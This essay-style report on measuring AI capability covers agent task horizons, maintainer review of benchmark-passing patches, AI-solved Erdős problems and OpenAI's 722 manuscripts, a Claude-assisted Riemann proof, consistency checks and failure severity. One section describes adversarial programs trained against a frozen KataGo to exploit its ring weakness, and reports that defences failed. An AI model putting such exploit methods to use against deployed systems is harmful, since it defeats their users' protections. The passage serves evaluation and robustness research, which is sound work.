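By October, OpenAI's agents had a higher success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they'd had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. This comparison doesn't depend on a fitted curve, but changes in the mix of tasks could have contributed to the increase.

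The trend at 80% depends much more on the curve. Drawing a separate curve through the two published rates for each month gives:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

This fits Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has risen slowly. But if both months' curves have the same slope, all the horizons roughly quadrupled, doubling about every three and a half months, which is slightly faster than the recent pace of METR's chart. So the four success rates are compatible with real work either falling behind the benchmark or keeping up with it.

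METR warns about this weakness in its own method. A two-parameter curve can't fit success on short and long tasks separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks may appear to have a *shorter* 80% horizon. A constant share of impossible requests could have a similar effect at OpenAI, because success on short tasks would soon reach its ceiling while success on long tasks kept improving. Naam tries to correct for such requests, and his series covers June to October, so his result may hold despite these objections. A more convincing test would compare success on the same kinds of short task month by month, without fitting a curve.

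AI could contribute a lot to research even if its unaided success rate rose slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. People remained in control, and most of the benefit came from using the models as assistants. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. He also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

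### Would the people in charge accept the work?

Benchmarks usually accept a program if it passes a set of tests. A project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into its code, also care whether a change is readable and breaks nothing else. METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and said which they would merge. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

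To measure that inconsistency, METR also had the maintainers review 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. A benchmark score that falls when maintainers review the code therefore doesn't prove that the AI is worse than a person, because good human code fails the same review almost a third of the time. But 68% isn't the success rate of human programmers, because the 47 changes had already passed one review and the programmers may have revised them in response to comments. First drafts would presumably do worse.

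The agents had no chance to revise their work, and METR doesn't claim that the result shows a basic limit on their abilities. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate may well be lower for current models. The problems with scoring are less tied to particular models. OpenAI's audit found that many of the same benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, and the maintainers' reviews show that the tests also accept code that a project would reject. A single pass rate can contain both kinds of error, which won't necessarily cancel out.

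In a more recent example, METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, according to The Decoder. Many were not very original, though he praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The best agent improved the training speed by only about 1.5%, so the share of ideas that are acceptable needs to be measured separately from their importance.

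Research questions require even more judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. With no successes in two attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence), so the study provides little evidence of how often agents fail at research. It is more useful for showing where they fail. The agents could have passed both questions on a benchmark that scored only whether the experiments ran.

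The original researchers are well qualified to judge but not neutral, because they had their own view of what a good answer looked like. They might also reject a sound approach by another human team. Asking them to grade AI and human attempts without knowing which was which would separate the quality of the work from their preference for their own approach.

### Work that depends on judgement

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker at tasks that depend on judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers likewise think they are still better than their agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Infobae reports that some complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers attributed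 all the central ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

The people giving these accounts are judging their own contribution and may give themselves too much credit. Their accounts also describe only the present. One pre-training researcher believed he had better judgement about which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

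People who see these agents fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks still value them very highly, in some cases above a human assistant. Of 28 researchers asked, 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

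Such preferences don't show that the agents are more reliable than the engineer. An agent starts work at once, can run in many copies, and its work can be discarded without offending anyone. The researchers may prefer it for its speed even if they expect it to make more mistakes. An AI company's employees are also unusually skilled at using its products and have an interest in the products' success.

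### The missing human success rate

Neither OpenAI's data nor Google's include how often people succeed at the same tasks, so a 46% success rate may not be far below human level. The curve fitted to METR's contractors gives success rates of 42% and 33% at the midpoints of OpenAI's two groups, slightly below the agents' 46% and 35%. OpenAI's staff would probably do much better than METR's contractors, because they know the code and have a reason to finish. But a colleague would also fail at some of the staff's requests, and nobody has measured how many.

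Naam's figures show that agents are less reliable at real research than benchmarks suggested, but they don't show that agents are less reliable than people. Similarly, a model that beats professionals on METR's tasks may not beat a company's engineers at their own work, because the move from test to job changes the people's success rate as well as the model's. If the model drops from 70% to 46% and the people rise from 57% to 80% because they now know the code, the model goes from 13 points ahead to 34 points behind. If vague requests and broken tools lower both rates equally, the model keeps its lead.

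A company could test whether benchmark success rates hold in its own work by sending a random sample of real requests to both an agent and a colleague, with the same wording and the same opportunity to ask questions. Reviewers would then grade the results without knowing who produced them. Detecting a difference between 46% for agents and 60% for people would take about 196 independent tasks on each side. At three hours a task and $150 an hour, the human half would cost about $88,000. That is about 37 days of computing for the median OpenAI researcher's agents, which use $2,400 worth a day at list prices.

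## When is one success enough, and when does one failure count against the claim?

One verified success is enough to support a claim that an AI system has done something no person had done before. A claim that the system does such things reliably needs a success rate. A claim that it never does worse than a competent person is harder to defend than either, because a single repeatable failure refutes it. Research mathematics and the board game Go show how much these differences matter.

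### Two of 68 open problems

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues the many hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. For the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August 2026. He picked those that looked hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

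The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various agent programs, and it solved three more. Over all attempts, its record was:

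| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | |

The fixed-budget score of 2 in 68, or 3%, is the only figure that allows a comparison between models, since all five had the same conditions. Two successes against none is too small a difference to rank them, but Astra's two successes weren't luck, because it solved problems 74 and 126 all ten times in repeated attempts.

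The total of five supports an existence claim for each of those problems, but it isn't a success rate of 7%, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. Counting attempts also gives 7% (14 successes in 192), but ten of the 14 came from the same two problems. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the larger budgets made a difference. The remaining 63 problems had no successes in 172 attempts, which implies an average success rate below about 1.7% per attempt, with 95% confidence.

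Astra may be better at finding proofs than these figures suggest, because it also has to write them in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points in a plane, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that nobody had yet put into Lean.

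### Why a low rate is no objection, and why it still matters

A mathematician who wants problem 571 solved has little reason to mind that two of Astra's three attempts failed. The proof checker rejects failed attempts, so they cost money but don't mislead anyone. A 3% success rate therefore doesn't count against the claim that Astra solved problems people had not.

Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 are unsolved. The benchmark draws only on the unsolved ones, so people start with a score of zero however good they are. Astra's two solutions therefore do not show that it is a better mathematician than people. A fair comparison would use new problems that neither side had tried and have both sides put in a comparable amount of effort.

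Somebody also has to check that the result is new, because a claim to have solved an open problem can be false even if the proof is correct. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, had missed. "Open" on the website meant that he didn't know of a solution.

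The cost of a success includes the failed attempts, so counting only the successful ones can greatly underestimate it. Astra's two solutions in the fixed-budget run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Over all attempts, Epoch spent more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solved problems.

When no computer checks the results, the number of attempts also affects how much we should trust them. Suppose a system tries 4,000 problems, solves 3% and produces a convincing but wrong proof for another 2%. Its developer would announce 200 solutions, of which 80 were wrong. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results around the start of August, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems its model had failed to solve.

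### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In a much larger release on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Dividing either 722 or 372 by 4,000 does not give the success rate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain several consequences or alternative proofs of one result. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

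The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If all 4,000 attempts had used that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof, according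 to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Three in 722 is a poor estimate of the error rate, because readers had only had a day to find errors.

Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about OpenAI's August results.

Lean also can't show who did the work. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. The exceptions include two of the most prominent results, one about the Riemann zeta function and one about the Hodge conjecture. People also edited the zeta manuscript to make it easier to read. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat claims about single-agent solutions as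 unverified until others can replicate them, which they can't do without the model.

Some of the problems were so specific that some mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, those results may still be correct and new, but they are weaker evidence of superhuman ability, because a system that chooses its own questions can choose ones it can answer.

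The release did include solutions to problems that Bloom had chosen beforehand. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 (25%) as solved, many of them by OpenAI's unreleased model. This rate isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

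The checks addressed the obvious ways such a proof could mislead. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was identical to the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge had not proved something easier. Sutherland found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, so it is unlikely to have passed because of a bug in one of them. Anthropic staff have since used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed independent checks.

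International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided in early December whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody had yet published a complete account that people can read, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understood the proof. These are good reasons to keep studying the proof, but they give little reason to doubt that it is correct.

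Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, and he says he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. His account supports the claim that a mathematician working with an AI proved the hypothesis, but not the claim that the AI could have done so alone.

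Even the claim that no person had done it is slightly uncertain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, a person had a proof first, and Alpöge and Claude's proof would be just as valid but no longer an example of something beyond unaided humans.

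### A Go program with a repeatable weakness

KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues trained another program, an *adversary*, solely to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed while the adversary played it repeatedly, and they let the adversary use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which loses under the scoring rules computers use, although human players would have considered KataGo the winner. The researchers then protected KataGo against this trick and trained a new adversary, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat professionals.

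The new adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary isn't a strong player in general, and human amateurs can beat it.

People can copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

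In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the ring, which KataGo's developers had already done; repeated rounds of training against new adversaries; and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attack, but none withstood a new adversary trained specifically to beat it. The version that KataGo's developers had retrained lost 91% of its games to its new adversary, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

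### Is KataGo still superhuman?

KataGo is still superhuman if the claim is about opponents who play normally. Professionals who do so lose almost every game, and finding a trick that beats it doesn't change those results. People have blind spots too, and few could withstand an opponent that had practised against an unchanging copy of them.

But a professional who lost to the ring once would learn to watch for it, while an unmodified KataGo will keep losing to it indefinitely. The amateur's success also shows that an attacker doesn't need a machine once somebody has found the weakness. People told that a program is superhuman may reasonably infer that it won't lose to a trick an amateur would see through. On this view, a program should be called superhuman only if its worst-case performance is at least as good as a competent person's.

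Requiring that no strategy can defeat a system is sensible for systems that face people with a reason to defeat them, such as fraud detectors. But nobody can prove that a system meets this requirement, because there could always be an untried strategy. People can only test this by trying to break the system, so anyone who makes the claim should report who tried, how much access they had and how long they spent.

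For a known weakness, the choice between the two readings depends partly on how many opponents will exploit it. Suppose that a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who use the trick, while a professional wins 80% and 100%. If *q* is the share of opponents who use the trick, the program has the better record when:

0.99(1 − q) + 0.03q > 0.80(1 − q) + q

q < 0.19/1.16

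The program wins more games than the professional as long as fewer than about 16% of opponents use the trick. That share can grow quickly once someone publishes the method, especially if there is money to be won. The program could then become worse than the professional even though neither has changed.

### Finding errors that no person can judge

A Go player can tell when KataGo has lost a game, but it is much harder to tell whether a superhuman program has misjudged a single position, because no person can judge the position better than the program. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes comparing the program's answers to related questions. Unlike repeated runs of the same task, this method changes the question in a way that determines how the answers should be related.

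Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since a team can't win without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't yet tell which. In general, the tester finds inputs related in a known way, P, which means their correct answers must satisfy a relation Q. If the model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

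The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. They looked for changes to the position that should have left the rating the same:

| Change | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
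| Playing the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, and the rotated boards were artificial positions that seldom occur in master games. But in a position from a real master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played it, the estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

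Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random inputs can therefore understate how often a system fails when someone is looking for its failures.

These failures refute the claim that Leela judges every position correctly, but not the weaker claim that it plays better chess than people, who would also contradict themselves if they had to put a number on 400,000 positions. Passing the checks would prove less than failing them, because answers can agree with each other and all be wrong. For example, a forecaster that answered 50% to every question would be useless but would still pass the Argentina test.

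GPT-4 did worse than the chess programs on this kind of test. For instance, it predicted that sporting records would get worse in some later years, which is impossible. In 2025 Paleka and colleagues extended the method to forecasts more generally, measuring inconsistency by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the contradictions. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore give an early indication, before the outcomes are known, of which forecasters are better, but it doesn't show that any of them is better than people.

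### Should the severity of failures count?

Two systems can have the same success rate and do very different amounts of harm when they fail. Suppose that a minor failure costs $500 and a severe one $50,000, and that people and two imaginary systems each do 10,000 jobs:

| | People | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Minor failures | 198 | 99 | 90 |
| Severe failures | 2 | 1 | 10 |
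| Total loss | $199,000 | $99,500 | $545,000 |
| Average loss per job | $19.90 | $9.95 | $54.50 |

Both systems fail half as often as people. System D also halves the loss, while System E nearly triples it. If *s* is the share of a system's 100 failures that are severe, it does less damage than people when:

100 × [500(1 − s) + 50,000s] < 199,000

s < 3%

System E is above that limit because a tenth of its failures are severe. It still fails less often than people, so it "outperforms people" on success rate but not on losses, which a buyer would probably care about more.

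One objection to counting severity is that somebody has to put a price on each kind of harm. If a severe failure cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, System E would lose $95,000, less than the $109,000 people would lose. Reporting how often each kind of failure occurs lets readers apply their own prices, which is especially useful when the harm is an injury or a death.

Severe failures are also so rare that System E would usually have none in a test of 300 jobs, and the test would then fail to distinguish it from System D.
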